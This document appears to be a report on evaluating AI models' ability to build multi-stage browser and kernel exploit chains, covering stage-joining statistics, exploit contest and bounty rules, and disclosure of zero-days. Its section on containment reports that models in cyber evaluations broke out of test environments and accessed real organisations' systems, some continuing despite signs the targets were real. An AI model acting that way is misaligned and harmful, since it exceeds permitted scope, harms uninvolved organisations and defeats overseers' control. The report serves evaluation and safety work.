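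The 72-hour limit matches the three days that GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra took to build its Chrome exploit. XBOW's longer chain took six days, so testers could let a few attempts continue past 72 hours to see whether extra time helps. Twenty attempts is a fairly small sample. If all of them fail, the true success rate could still be as high as about 14 percent, at 95 percent confidence. Fifty runs give a better estimate of an exploit's reliability. If it works every time, its true success rate is probably above 94 percent.

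The computing needs are modest. ExploitGym (Wang et al.) gave each agent four processor cores and 8 GB of memory. If each practice machine gets the same, which is a guess, one attempt needs 12 cores and 24 GB. Running all 20 attempts at once would take 240 cores and 480 GB, which fits on one of that study's largest servers, with 288 virtual processors and 1,080 GB. A model that recompiles all of Chrome would need considerably more memory.

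One *ExploitBench* environment takes about 80 GB of storage for V8 alone. If each of the 20 attempts needs 250 GB for Chrome, the kernel and the virtual machines, which is again a guess, the total is 5 TB. If each final run takes ten minutes, including starting a new machine, ten machines could test one exploit 50 times in under an hour. Even if all 20 attempts produced an exploit, the 1,000 runs would take about 17 hours. Model usage and the expert who builds the reference chain would probably cost much more than the machines.

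## Scoring the joining of stages separately from the stages

A model may be able to build every stage of a chain but fail at integration, which means making separately working stages run in sequence as one exploit on one target. A test that records only whether the model reached the end point gives the same score to a model that joins stages badly and one that can't build them. An expert who already has good stages might benefit greatly from the second model if it joins stages well, but hardly at all from the first.

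### Why working stages may not fit together

Developers usually test a stage from a clean starting point, but in a chain it starts from whatever the previous stage left behind. The previous stage may have corrupted memory that the program is about to use, which can crash the program before the next stage finishes. Calif's researchers describe the early part of their Chrome chain as among its most fragile, because V8's automatic memory clean-up could disturb the memory layout that part depended on. To prevent this, Claude and Codex kept a critical part of the exploit free of anything that might trigger the clean-up.

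The next stage may also need information that the previous one can't supply. Calif's first V8 bug gave access only to memory inside the engine sandbox, but the exploit for the second bug needed addresses from outside it. The researchers used a third bug just to leak those addresses. The attack on the GPU process also needed a leak, so two of the five bugs crossed no boundary.

Two stages may each work, but on different versions of the target. Calif's published renderer exploit relies on memory positions from one build of Chrome 146 on Windows. Pedhapati warns that some positions in GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra's published exploit may be slightly off.

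A stage can even depend on something that only the practice target has. Calif's engine-sandbox escape at first used a test function that only V8's command-line shell offers, so Claude needed a hint to move the exploit to Chrome. The hint pointed Claude towards producing the same effect with abilities from the first stage. Both stages already worked, but Claude had missed that the first could help the second.

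Finally, a stage that fails can crash the target, which ends the attempt however good the later stages are.

### What the stage results predict

The probability of completing a chain is the product of each stage's probability of success, given that the earlier stages succeeded. For three stages:

P(chain) = P(stage 1) × P(stage 2, given stage 1) × P(stage 3, given stages 1 and 2)

Suppose a model builds the first stage in 60 percent of attempts, the second in 50 percent and the third in 40 percent, each tested on its own. If joining the stages adds no difficulty, the model should complete the chain in 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.4, or 12 percent, of attempts. If it completes the chain in only 5 percent of attempts, joining has reduced the expected successes by 58 percent.

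This conclusion assumes that the separately measured rates are the ones in the formula. When testers measure the third stage on its own, they start the model from a prepared state, perhaps an expert's working version of the first two stages. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) points out that such a test can't establish how well the model would do from a state it had reached itself.

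They also show that multiplying the stages' success rates fails when the stages' results share a cause. For example, a model might choose a good or bad approach at the start of an attempt, so that the same attempts tend to succeed at every stage. The example chain could then succeed in up to 40 percent of attempts, the rate for its hardest stage. A result of 12 percent would look like perfect joining even though failures to join the stages had prevented most of the possible successes.

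Other routes to success can also hide the difficulty of joining stages. *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* (Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues, 2024) multiplied the success rates of individual steps to predict the success rate of whole tasks, then compared the predictions with real rates. It used ten tasks involving programming, logic and mathematics, with 100 full attempts at each task and 100 attempts at each step. When a full attempt had to get every step right in the set order, only one task's real rate fell outside the prediction's confidence interval. When only the final answer counted, the predictions were generally too low, and seven of the ten real rates fell outside. The models, GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo, are old, but newer models can also find routes that the testers didn't plan. To measure joining, testers should count only chains that use the assigned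 stages and report other successes separately.

Giving credit for the best of several attempts has the opposite effect, because it can make joining the stages look difficult when it isn't. Under *ExploitBench*'s best-of-three rule, stages with true success rates of 60, 50 and 40 percent would score about 94, 88 and 78 percent, which multiply to 64 percent. If joining added no difficulty, the full chain would succeed in 12 percent of single attempts but score only 32 percent under the same rule. Joining would appear to halve the success rate, so testers should calculate all these rates from single attempts.

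### Building an exploit and running it

A finished exploit's reliability is separate from the rate at which a model builds exploits. If an exploit has four stages and each works in 90 percent of runs, the whole exploit works in about 66 percent. Testers who run each finished exploit only once mix the two rates. A model that builds a chain in 12 percent of attempts, with 66 percent reliability, would score about 8 percent, and testers could mistake the shortfall for failures to join the stages. Testers should therefore decide beforehand how often an exploit must work in repeated runs to count as built.

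While building a chain, a model can save its working stages, so it still has the first two if it fails at the third. But a finished exploit that fails partway through usually has to start again from the beginning.

Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues calculated how much it helps a system to keep its progress after a failure when successes are rare. Suppose a chain has k stages, the system passes each one with probability p, and it gets B tries, each at a single stage. If every failure sends it back to the start, its chance of finishing is approximately B × pᵏ. If it keeps its progress, the chance is approximately (B × p)ᵏ / k!, which is usually much higher.

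They then analysed a published 2024 test in which two Gemini models each failed all ten tries at every one of four steps. If every failure means starting again, these results support, with 97.5 percent confidence, the claim that a model has less than a 1 percent chance of finishing within 169 tries. If the model keeps its progress, the claim holds for only 10 tries. Both figures assume that the results from prepared states carry over and that no other route exists. Ten failures per stage are therefore weak evidence that a model couldn't build a chain over several days while saving its work.

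### A test with four conditions

Testers can measure the joining of stages separately from the other skills by giving the model different amounts of help with the same chain. The results below are invented and describe a three-stage chain.

| Condition | What the model receives | What it has to do | Chains completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All stages supplied | A working program for each stage | Join them | 80% |
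| One stage missing | Working programs for the other two stages, and the bug for the missing one | Build a stage that fits, then join all three | 48%, 40% or 32%, depending on the stage |
| Only the bugs supplied | A description and the fix for each bug | Build all three stages and join them | 5% |
| Nothing supplied | Only the target and its documentation | Find bugs, build the stages and join them | 1% |

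The first condition measures joining almost directly, because the model starts with working stages. Testers shouldn't take those stages from a finished chain, because such stages would already fit together. It would be better to have experts build them separately and leave the mismatches in place, as long as one expert has managed to join them.

Comparing the first two conditions shows how hard it is to build a particular stage that fits the others. When testers withhold the first stage, success falls from 80 to 48 percent, which suggests that the model builds a suitable first stage 60 percent of the time. The same calculation gives 50 and 40 percent for the other two stages. Testers can also withhold a stage that crosses no boundary, such as an address leak, without mentioning it, to see whether the model notices that it needs one.

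When the model gets only the bugs, its expected success rate is the product of the three stage rates and the 80 percent joining rate, which is 9.6 percent. Its actual rate is 5 percent. Joining finished stages accounts for the drop from 12 percent, the product of the stage rates alone, to 9.6 percent. The remaining drop appears only when the model has to do everything in one attempt. It could come from poor long-term planning or from a tendency to build stages that are harder to join than an expert's.

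To distinguish these explanations, testers can repeat the first condition with working stages that the model built in earlier attempts. Højmark and colleagues similarly started each step from one of the model's own successful attempts at the previous steps. If the model joins its own stages as well as it joins the experts' stages, planning becomes the more likely explanation.

Comparing the last two conditions measures how well the model finds and chooses bugs. For a single bug, the ExploitGym benchmark by Wang and colleagues already resembles the third condition.

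The four conditions shouldn't all have the same token budget. AISI warns that a fixed budget runs out on the longest tasks first, so a failure may mean only that the model needed more tokens. Its cyber range The Last Ones, a simulated environment for practising attacks, would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model AISI tested could complete it with a budget below 30 million tokens. If the third condition gets no more budget than the first, the results will exaggerate the difficulty of doing everything in one attempt.

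Large differences between conditions take few attempts to detect. Testers need about 35 attempts in each condition to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall in success rate from 80 to 48 percent at the usual 5 percent significance level. Comparing low success rates takes many more. Showing that a model with a true rate of 5 percent falls short of a predicted 12 percent takes about 140 attempts, even if the prediction is exact.

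The prediction will also be uncertain. If testers make 50 attempts at each stage and find success rates of 60, 50 and 40 percent, the predicted rate for the chain is 12 percent, but it could plausibly be from about 7 to 20 percent. Twenty attempts at the chain would reveal little about the true rate, since a model that succeeds 5 percent of the time has a 36 percent chance of failing all 20, and one that succeeds 12 percent of the time has an 8 percent chance.

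At $1,597 each, the cost of Sol Ultra's exploit, 140 attempts would cost about $224,000 in model charges. Testers can save most of that by choosing easier stages. If the stage results predict a 60 percent success rate and the model achieves 25 percent, joining has again eliminated 58 percent of the expected successes, but about 20 attempts are enough to detect the loss. A chain of moderately easy stages is therefore a better test of joining than the hardest chain available. Comparing the last two conditions would still be expensive, because distinguishing a 5 percent success rate from 1 percent takes nearly 300 attempts in each.

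### Is joining a separate skill?

One view is that joining stages depends on a separate ability to plan a long project and track what each part needs from the others. The clearest evidence is that Claude Opus 4.8 failed to combine its primitives in Anthropic's Windows trial. In ExploitBench, GPT-5.5 showed every ability except native code in a single attempt at one V8 bug.

The people who have built chains with AI also treat joining the stages as a separate task. XBOW, which made its stages interchangeable, ran integration as one of five parallel lines of work, according to Dolan-Gavitt. Calif's researchers think people still have an advantage in long reasoning across many layers of software. Claude's difficulty in moving their exploit from the shell to Chrome fits that view.

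Pedhapati takes the opposite view, that exploit development is mostly a search with clear intermediate goals. In this view, the model has to reach the next useful state, check it and continue, and joining two stages is another step in that search. Sol Ultra's main agent gave sub-agents large parts of the exploit to build, rejected incorrect results and combined the rest. Its working context filled up and was condensed 33 times, by more than 90 percent on average, but it could recover the details from files saved along the way.

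Sol Ultra's success is weaker evidence of planning ability because Pedhapati's instructions had already divided the work into three stages, so the model didn't have to devise the overall plan. Sol Medium and Grok 4.5 failed in the same trial, but their failures are weak evidence about joining the stages, because neither model ever had a full set of parts to join.

The ExploitBench results give the engineering view more support. Mythos Preview's counts for each tier imply that it got from an ability inside the engine sandbox to one outside it 60 percent of the time, and from there to native code 86 percent of the time. ExploitBench describes the first step as almost certain for Mythos Preview because it counts only the 21 bugs on which the model succeeded. Most of the losses came at the engine-sandbox escape, which is itself a stage. GPT-5.5 did achieve its missing ability on the same bug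 through Codex for $17.80, which may reflect the better harness or just another try.

Calif's experience suggests the same about one part of joining, tuning the exploit for reliability. Its researchers told Claude and Codex how reliable the exploit should be, and the models tuned it with very little guidance. The researchers then tested the claimed reliability themselves.

For the strongest models, joining stages inside the renderer seems better explained as ordinary engineering, since the stages share one process and the model can easily check its progress. The evidence is much thinner for chains that continue into another process or the kernel. XBOW's and Calif's chains both left the renderer, but people directed the work, so these projects can't show whether a model would have joined the stages alone. Repeating the third condition of the four-condition test with a much larger budget could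 help decide the question. If joining is ordinary engineering, the success rate should rise towards the prediction from the first two conditions. A model that plans badly would still fall short of that prediction, even if it joins its own finished stages well.

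## Borrowing the rules of exploit contests and bounties

In an exploit contest, stages that work separately earn nothing unless they also run together as one attack. The best-known contest, Pwn2Own, has run for 19 years. Its organiser, the Zero Day Initiative, is a programme of the security company Trend Micro that buys vulnerabilities and reports them to vendors. Google runs similar schemes for its own software. People testing AI systems can borrow many of these programmes' rules, but some must be adapted to measure ability because the programmes are meant to get bugs fixed.

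### How Pwn2Own works

Two of Pwn2Own's 2026 events are relevant here. The one in Berlin in May included browsers and desktop operating systems, and the one in Cork, Ireland, in October included phones. For each event the organiser publishes a list of targets and prizes. The Zero Day Initiative's Berlin rules set these prizes for browsers:

| Browser | Code in the renderer only | Escape from the process sandbox | Renderer plus kernel exploit |
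|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome or Edge on Windows | $75,000 | $175,000 | $125,000 |
| Safari on macOS | $75,000 | $125,000 | $175,000 |
| Firefox on Windows | $50,000 | $100,000 | $100,000 |

A kernel exploit gives an attacker more control than an escape into the browser process, but it pays $50,000 less for Chrome and Edge. For Safari, the kernel exploit pays more. The prizes presumably reflect what the organiser most wants to buy, so they don't reliably show how deep or difficult an exploit is.

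Targets run the latest software with all updates and default settings. Nobody may start the browser from the command line, where an extra option could switch off a defence. Except in renderer-only entries, the exploit has to escape the sandbox completely. It also has to retrieve a piece of information, chosen by the organiser, that a sandboxed program can't normally read.

Entrants get three tries of ten minutes each within half an hour, and they may repair the exploit between tries. Once a try starts, they can't touch the exploit until they demonstrate the result. Under the rules, for example, an entrant who copies a password leaked by the first stage and pastes it into the second fails. Testers who want to measure whether an AI can integrate the stages of an exploit could adopt this rule unchanged.

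After a successful run, the entrant must immediately hand over the working exploit and a paper explaining every bug and the order in which the exploit uses them. The rest of the judging is private. The organiser may reduce the prize if there is a collision, which means that the organiser or the vendor can show it already knew about a bug. The public usually learns the verdict the same day, along with the number of bugs and sometimes their general class, while the vendor gets the details.

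The Zero Day Initiative's rules for its Ireland contest offered $300,000 for a remote exploit of a Google Pixel 10 or an iPhone 17, and $50,000 for a Samsung Galaxy S26. "Remote" meant an attack through a web page in the phone's default browser or through a radio connection such as Wi-Fi or Bluetooth. The exploit had to run code or retrieve protected information, but it didn't have to reach the kernel.

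### The 2026 results

Only one of the six browser entries in Berlin succeeded, according to the daily results in *Pwn2Own Berlin 2026* (Childs, 2026). Kernel entries did much better.

| Target in Berlin | Entries | Succeeded | Failed on stage | Withdrawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edge, escape from the process sandbox | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Safari, renderer only | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Firefox, renderer only | 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
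| Windows 11 kernel | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Red Hat Linux kernel | 6 | 4 | 1 | 1 |

Orange Tsai of the security company DEVCORE earned $175,000 for the Edge exploit, which combined four logic bugs. ForumTroll's sandbox escape also relied on a logic bug. A chain test that supplies only memory-corruption bugs would miss this way of escaping a browser.

The kernel entrants all started from an ordinary user account, so each of their exploits was at most one stage of a browser attack. One of the four successful Linux entries used an already known bug. Childs reports that the Berlin contest paid a total of $1,298,250 for 47 new vulnerabilities.

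Dotekomanie's *Hackeři prolomili Pixel 10 a odnesli si přes 560 tisíc dolarů* (2026) reports that three of four attempts on the Pixel 10 in Ireland succeeded, as did all seven on the Galaxy S26. KultureGeek's *Pwn2Own* lists prizes of $300,000, $150,000 and $112,500 for the three Pixel exploits. The $112,500 exploit used two bugs.

The Galaxy results show that prize size and bug count are poor measures of skill. On the first day, three teams each used a chain of four bugs. Origo's *Rájárt a rúd a Samsung Galaxy S26-ra* (2026) reports that Samsung already knew about three of the first team's bugs, but the team still earned $31,250. The third team, Ikotas Labs, received $11,000 even though only one of its bugs was already known. *Announcing Pwn2Own Berlin for 2026* (Childs, 2026) explains that later rounds pay less, so the random draw that decides the order of attempts probably accounts for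 the difference.

It is also unclear how much access the phone exploits gained. Cybernews' *Hackers crack Samsung Galaxy S26 with single email in zero-day attack* (2026) reports that Ikotas ran its own code on the Galaxy. Before the contest, Ikotas's chief executive had written that the company also had a chain for gaining higher privileges, but that chain remains unpublished. The headline's mention of a single email is also puzzling, because the rules for remote phone attacks don't list email as a route.

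None of this shows whether AI can build these exploits, because the rules for both events don't restrict AI assistance or ask entrants to declare it, and the daily results from Berlin don't mention whether anyone used it. Childs jokingly told entrants to "set aside your vibe coding" (writing software by prompting an AI), but ended the same announcement by welcoming exploits that were "vibe coded or not".

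### Google's programmes

Google's v8CTF and kernelCTF, both launched in 2023, are named after "capture the flag" hacking competitions, in which players prove they broke into a system by retrieving a secret text called the flag. Google runs the vulnerable software on its own servers and pays people whose exploits retrieve the flag. Both programmes have accepted n-days as well as zero-days, because Google wants to learn how people exploit bugs, not only which bugs exist. Google revises the terms from time to time.

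The Chrome Vulnerability Reward Program pays for new bugs, and more for working exploits. Researchers can submit a report at any time, with no live demonstration or time limit, and Google tries to reproduce it. According to Dolan-Gavitt, the first full-chain reward under the rules introduced in April 2026 was $250,000 for XBOW's exploit, which ended outside the process sandbox.

| Programme | Where the attack starts | Main proof | Where it ends on the ladder |
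|---|---|---|---|
| Pwn2Own, browsers | Web page | Live run on an updated machine, then the exploit and a full explanation | Native code in the renderer, code outside the process sandbox, or kernel control |
| Pwn2Own, phones (remote) | Web page or radio connection | The same, on an updated phone | Usually code outside the process sandbox |
| v8CTF | JavaScript sent to Google's server | The flag | Native code in the renderer |
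| kernelCTF | Ordinary program on Google's server | The flag | Kernel control |
| Chrome full-chain reward | Web page | An exploit that Google can reproduce | Code outside the process sandbox |

None of these programmes requires the ladder's last step, repeatable compromise of an unmodified device. Pwn2Own comes closest because it uses real, updated devices, but an exploit needs to work only once in three tries. If the tries are independent, an exploit that works 50 percent of the time would pass 87.5 percent of the time, and one that works 20 percent of the time would pass almost half the time.

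Google's judges are more independent when an exploit comes from another company's AI. XBOW used an OpenAI model, and Google competes with OpenAI, so Google had no commercial reason to exaggerate the result. Its reward is therefore better evidence that the exploit worked than a developer's own announcement would be. Because the reward was for the exploit, it doesn't establish how much of the work the model did.

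Rewards are also unreliable for comparing models over time, because the programmes change their terms when AI changes the supply of bugs. By March 2026, Chrome's security team had received more bug reports than in all of 2025, according to Google's *Stronger with every update* (2026). Google changed the reward programme to favour reports that add to what its own tools find, so a newer model could find more bugs than an older one but earn less.

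### How fast patching can invalidate an entry

An exploit for Pwn2Own has to work on the target's current version on the day of the contest. If the vendor fixes any bug in the chain the day before, months of work may be worth nothing. An update can also break the exploit without fixing any of the bugs.

This risk has grown quickly. Google fixed 1,072 security bugs in Chrome 149 and 150, more than in the previous 23 major versions combined. It releases security updates weekly and is testing twice-weekly releases. Registration for Berlin closed a week before the contest, so at least one Chrome update would normally have arrived in between. Childs gives no reasons for the three browser withdrawals, and nobody outside the teams can tell whether an update caused any of them.

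Long chains are most at risk because a fix for any one bug breaks the whole chain. Suppose each bug has a 5 percent chance of being fixed in any given week, independently of the others. A chain of *k* bugs survives *w* weeks with probability 0.95^(*k* × *w*). For three bugs, that is 86 percent after one week, 54 percent after four weeks and 2 percent after six months. The real risk varies from bug to bug, but a team that builds a chain in a week has a large advantage over one that needs half a year, so contest results may partly reflect speed rather than skill.

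Vendors' AI tools also make collisions more likely, since they may find the same bugs as the entrants.

### Turning the rules into an AI test

An AI test can avoid the patching problem by freezing the target. The testers install the current stable release with all its updates on a fixed date and record the exact builds. The exploit has to work on those builds, whatever the vendor fixes later. Testers can give the model the source code of that release but not the newest public code, which may already contain fixes like those behind BlueMoon.

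The testers should choose the target, and should do so late. Contest entrants pick whatever target suits them, and an AI developer would do the same. If the developer knew the target early, an expert could also spend months writing prompts and tools for that one browser, which would put much of the human skill into the harness before the test began. The developer could instead submit its model and harness first, and the testers could then draw the target at random from a published list. Pwn2Own already draws lots for the order of attempts, and the same method would work for choosing the target.

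The model then works for a fixed period with a fixed budget. Two weeks and $80,000 in model charges seems a fair allowance for a model that has to find its own bugs without expert direction, and is roughly double what XBOW's six-day project used. The testers log every human action word for word, including hints, restarts, permissions and choices between two drafts of the exploit.

At the deadline, the model's exploit goes to outside judges who have no financial interest in the result. They set up clean machines themselves, put new secrets on them and run the exploit without changing it. A limit of ten minutes per run, as at Pwn2Own, is reasonable. At that limit, fifty runs would take a little over eight hours on one machine, not counting resets. The judges should report the first run separately and allow no repairs between runs.

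A test should treat collisions differently from the way a contest does. An organiser that buys bugs has good reason to pay less for one the vendor already knows about. But if the vendor kept the bug secret, it was just as hard for the model to find, so it should count in full. A bug whose fix was public before the freeze should count as an n-day. If the fix becomes public during the test, how the bug should count depends on whether the model could have seen the fix, which is another reason to cut off internet access.

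The judges can also run the exploit on whatever version is current when they finish. If it still works, it would have endangered ordinary users that day. If it fails, the AI system still showed that it could exploit the frozen target, but the attack might not have worked for long.

Finally, the judges publish the verdict before the technical details. A useful verdict would state the starting and end points, the success rate and the test conditions. The judges can also publish a cryptographic hash of the exploit file, a short fingerprint that changes if the file does, to prevent anyone from substituting a better exploit later. The kernelCTF rules have used this method for zero-days, with the entrant sending the flag and the hash first and the exploit after a fix exists.

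### What a contest can't show

In Ireland, 51 of 63 attempts (81 percent) succeeded, according to Dotekomanie. These were exploits that skilled teams thought were good enough to bring. Ikotas announced on 1 October, five days before the event, that it had exploits for both the Pixel and the Galaxy. Spectators saw the final minutes of that work, but not how long it took or how many ideas failed.

The entrants are also an unusual group. Hackread's *Pwn2Own Berlin 2026 Closes With $1.3 Million in Zero-Day Payouts* (2026) reports that Berlin ran out of places for the first time. *Pwn2Own Ireland 2026* (Childs, 2026) says the organiser therefore capped entries for Ireland at 80 and required at least $15,000 in past bounties, with up to ten places for newcomers. KultureGeek warns against using the results to rank products, since a device with no recorded defeat may not have faced a comparable set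 of attacks.

A single AI success has the same weakness. Even if the developer reports every attempt, one success in one attempt is compatible, at 95 percent confidence, with a true success rate from 2.5 to 100 percent. If the developer made an unknown number of earlier attempts in private, the result provides almost no information about the rate. Five attempts on the scale proposed above would cost $400,000 in model charges, and two successes in five would still leave the rate between about 5 and 85 percent.

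The reply is that some decisions don't depend on the success rate. One verified success shows that the capability exists, even if later attempts fail. An attacker who gets a single working exploit can use it against many people, as the groups that shared BlueMoon did. A government could also afford to use a model that succeeds only once in 20 attempts. This reply is right when the question is whether a model can build a full chain at all, and a contest can answer that question more cheaply than a long series of trials.

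Pwn2Own's published rules don't bar an AI developer's staff from entering a model's exploit, provided they meet the ordinary entry conditions. A win would prove that the exploit worked on a fully updated device in front of independent judges. To prove that the model had built it, the company would also need to let those judges examine the complete log of the work.

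## Handling the zero-days and working exploits a test produces

At Pwn2Own, winning exploits go to an organiser responsible for getting the bugs fixed. An AI test has no such organiser, yet it can produce just as many bugs. Anthropic reported 62 vulnerabilities to Google alone during the research behind a set of exploits it described in October 2026, according to the Japanese outlet Mynavi News. Pwn2Own's whole Berlin contest produced 47. Before the first run, testers therefore need to decide who will handle the findings.

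### Agreeing who owns the findings

A test may involve an AI developer, an outside testing company, a government body and the makers of the target software. Their contract should specify who reports the bugs, who may publish the results and when, who receives any bounty, and whether the developer may train future models on the transcripts. It should also forbid sales to exploit brokers, who pay for bugs that stay secret.

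Confidentiality terms can easily be too strict. Project Glasswing, which Anthropic launched in April 2026, lets about 50 partners use Mythos Preview to find flaws in important software. The partners asked for confidentiality agreements, but Anthropic later loosened them so that partners could share key information more widely, according to Tech Brew. Anthropic's bug bounty avoids this problem because anyone who submits a report lets Anthropic share the details with third parties as needed to fix the flaw. A test contract needs the same permission, because a bug found in Chrome may be in a library that many other products use.

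### Keeping the test away from real systems

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had left an isolated test environment and reached Hugging Face's production systems. Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own evaluation runs. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that three models gained unauthorised access to real organisations in a total of six runs.

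| Model | What was affected | Response to signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | One organisation's credentials and a database with several hundred rows of production data | Continued in all four runs |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 15 systems that ran its malicious code, including one at a security company, whose credentials and other infrastructure it then accessed | Decided that it was still in a simulation |
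| Internal research model | One company's internet-facing application | Stopped |

All six runs took place in or around a test environment run by Irregular. The prompts told the models that they had no internet access, but they did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular. The earliest incidents happened in April, but nobody noticed them until July. Neither of the two organisations that Anthropic had reached by 30 July had detected the activity.

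A different problem arose in a government test by AISI, which reported on 4 August that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet. The testers had deliberately given the model internet access. AISI found no resulting harm, according to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems*.

Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on 23 July, the day it began its review, and has since resumed them with more controls, including a classifier that monitors the models in real time. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* adds that the company planned new rules for outside testers and moved 150 product engineers to security work. Anthropic also acknowledged that its pre-release audits had given no warning of such severe misbehaviour. It now gives models a deliberately misconfigured exercise with no permitted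 solution, to see whether they go outside the permitted targets. OpenAI also paused some model work, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026), and published an independent review of its incident by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models.

In July, Anthropic thought the incidents were closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' alignment. Later that summer it described them as both, and criticised the models' motivated reasoning and their willingness to do harm to complete a narrow task.

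Testers therefore can't rely on the prompt or the model's judgement to contain a test. Before the first run, someone should try every route out of the test network, and during the run, someone with the authority to stop it should watch the logs. The network should carry only the agent's connection to the model that controls it. OpenAI's models got out through a zero-day, so any software that isolates the test is a possible target. The prompt should also state which systems are in scope. Anthropic thinks this would probably have prevented its incidents.

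### Why a working chain needs tighter storage

Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for zero-days in widely used products, often publishes code that demonstrates a bug. The team argues in its disclosure FAQ (Google Project Zero, 2019) that this seldom helps attackers, because the code usually covers only one part of a chain and finishing the rest takes substantial work. It adds that anyone able to do that work could usually have built a similar chain without the published code. The team concedes that full chains may be an exception.

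In a chain test, the model has already done that work, and the transcripts show how to repair the exploit when an update breaks it. A stolen chain could also spread quickly, as BlueMoon did.

Project Zero's storage rules are a reasonable minimum. Normally, only the team and a few engineers who work with it part-time can read unpublished reports, and other Google staff can't. The team also declines most requests to share reports with other affected companies, because such sharing has led to leaks and slower fixes.

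Testers should encrypt each stage of a chain separately and have different people hold the keys, so that one stolen key doesn't expose the whole exploit. They should log every access to the exploit and keep it off any machine with an internet connection. An AI developer also has to keep the test transcripts out of its ordinary logs and training data. Otherwise a later model could learn the exploit, which would endanger users and spoil future tests on the same bugs.

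### Confirming, reporting and retesting

A person should confirm each bug before the vendor has to spend time on it. Anthropic had three researchers check one Firefox bug before reporting it. By the time they submitted it, Claude had found 50 more inputs that crashed the browser, and Mozilla encouraged Anthropic to send everything in bulk without checking each one. A large vendor may prefer speed, but a small project may have nobody to sort through the reports. VulnCheck describes one set of AI findings that included three false positives, an ordinary bug and only one confirmed vulnerability. It adds that maintainers have to work out whether an attacker can reach the flaw and whether someone has already reported it.

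A working chain proves that an attacker can reach the bugs it uses. Any other bugs the model found along the way, which may far outnumber those in the chain, need separate checks to determine whether an attacker can reach them.

If a chain runs through Chrome and Windows, Google and Microsoft should each receive only the bugs in their own product. Both should also learn that the bugs form a working chain and where it ends, because that makes the fix more urgent. Fixing either product breaks the chain, but an attacker could still combine the remaining bugs with new ones.

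After the fix, testers should retest each bug separately with the input that triggers it, because an update can break the full chain without repairing every flaw. Project Zero reports several cases in which a vendor's first patch was incomplete or introduced a new vulnerability. Testers should use the version that people install. One Linux flaw from Anthropic's October research had been fixed in the main kernel while distributions were at different stages of adopting the fix. Mynavi News notes that The Hacker News could find no public record of the fix for an Android flaw that Anthropic called fixed.

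### How long vendors get

Testers need to set a deadline because some vendors are slow without one. For over a decade before Project Zero adopted deadlines, its researchers let vendors choose the publication date. Many fixes took more than six months, and some never came. By July 2025, vendors had fixed 95.5 percent of the vulnerabilities Project Zero reported under a 90-day deadline before it published them.

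The table compares Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* with Google Project Zero's *90+30 policy*.

| Term | Anthropic | Project Zero |
|---|---|---|
| Time for the vendor to release a fix | 90 days | 90 days |
| Possible extension | 14 days, if the vendor is making progress | 14 days, if a fix will arrive within them |
| Wait between the fix and full technical details | Usually 45 days | 30 days |
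| Time to fix a flaw that attackers are already using | 7 days, plus up to 7 more | 7 days, plus up to 3 more |
| Early public notice | Only a hash until the vendor has the report | Vendor, product and dates, within about a week of the report |

Suppose a chain uses a V8 bug that Google fixes on day 20 and a Windows bug that Microsoft fixes on day 80. The technical details could appear on days 65 and 125 under Anthropic's terms, and would appear on days 50 and 110 under Project Zero's. An account of the whole chain should wait for the later of the two dates.

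Project Zero began giving early notice as a trial in July 2025. Willis (2025) announced the trial and explained that companies often depend on someone else's code, such as a chip maker's driver, and may not know that they'll soon have a fix to pass on. The notice contains no technical details. The trial was still running in November 2026, when Google Project Zero listed six overdue vulnerabilities, five of them in Google's own Android and Pixel products. The browser and desktop kernel fixes it listed for 2026 were quicker. Three V8 bugs took 12 to 58 days to fix, two Windows bugs took 8 and 19, and five Linux kernel bugs took 7 to 31.

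VulnCheck points out that Anthropic promises in one part of its policy to share details after 90 days or once a patch exists, whichever comes first, but adds the 45-day wait in another. Anthropic may mean brief details in the first case and full ones in the second, but a test contract should specify which details will be published when. About three weeks after Anthropic began publishing a list of its findings in May, VulnCheck also found ten that had passed the 90-day deadline without being disclosed.

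### When reports arrive faster than fixes

By 22 May 2026, Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 high- or critical-severity flaws to open-source maintainers, who had patched 75 of them. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) gives three reasons for the low number. Most reports were still within the 90-day disclosure window, some maintainers had probably fixed flaws without announcing it, and many were overloaded. A serious bug took two weeks to patch on average, and several maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down its reporting. Another 827 confirmed flaws were waiting to be reported.

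The backlog of flaws of all severities has since grown. Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, recorded 1,596 reported flaws and 97 known patches on 22 May. On 2 November, Anthropic listed 5,087 reports and 629 patches. The share patched had doubled from 6 to 12 percent, but the number of reported flaws without a known patch had tripled, from about 1,500 to 4,458. To keep up, Anthropic has also relaxed its checks. It sent 3,225 of the reports to maintainers without an outside firm's review, sometimes because the maintainers had asked for them.

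This backlog limits how much testing is reasonable. Suppose a test yields 60 valid bugs in one project whose maintainers can accept five reports a week. The last report goes out after about 12 weeks, and its 90-day disclosure period starts only then, so that bug could stay unfixed for nearly six months. Until then, the testers have to protect the details of the unfixed bugs and the working exploits for them.

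Testers should agree on a reporting rate with the maintainers before the test and pause new runs if the number of unreported bugs exceeds a set limit. They can also send a proposed patch with each report or pay someone to review the reports. If they don't need to measure bug discovery, they can avoid most of the problem by using n-days, which are vulnerabilities that are already publicly known.

### Committing to a result before revealing it

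Testers may be unable to show anyone their evidence for months after a test, but they can immediately publish a cryptographic hash of it, a file fingerprint that kernelCTF has used for zero-days. This doesn't reveal the evidence, because nobody can feasibly reconstruct a file from its hash. After the vulnerability is fixed, the testers publish the file, and anyone can hash it and check that the result matches. A match shows that the testers already had the file when they published the hash, because nobody can feasibly find two different files with the same hash.

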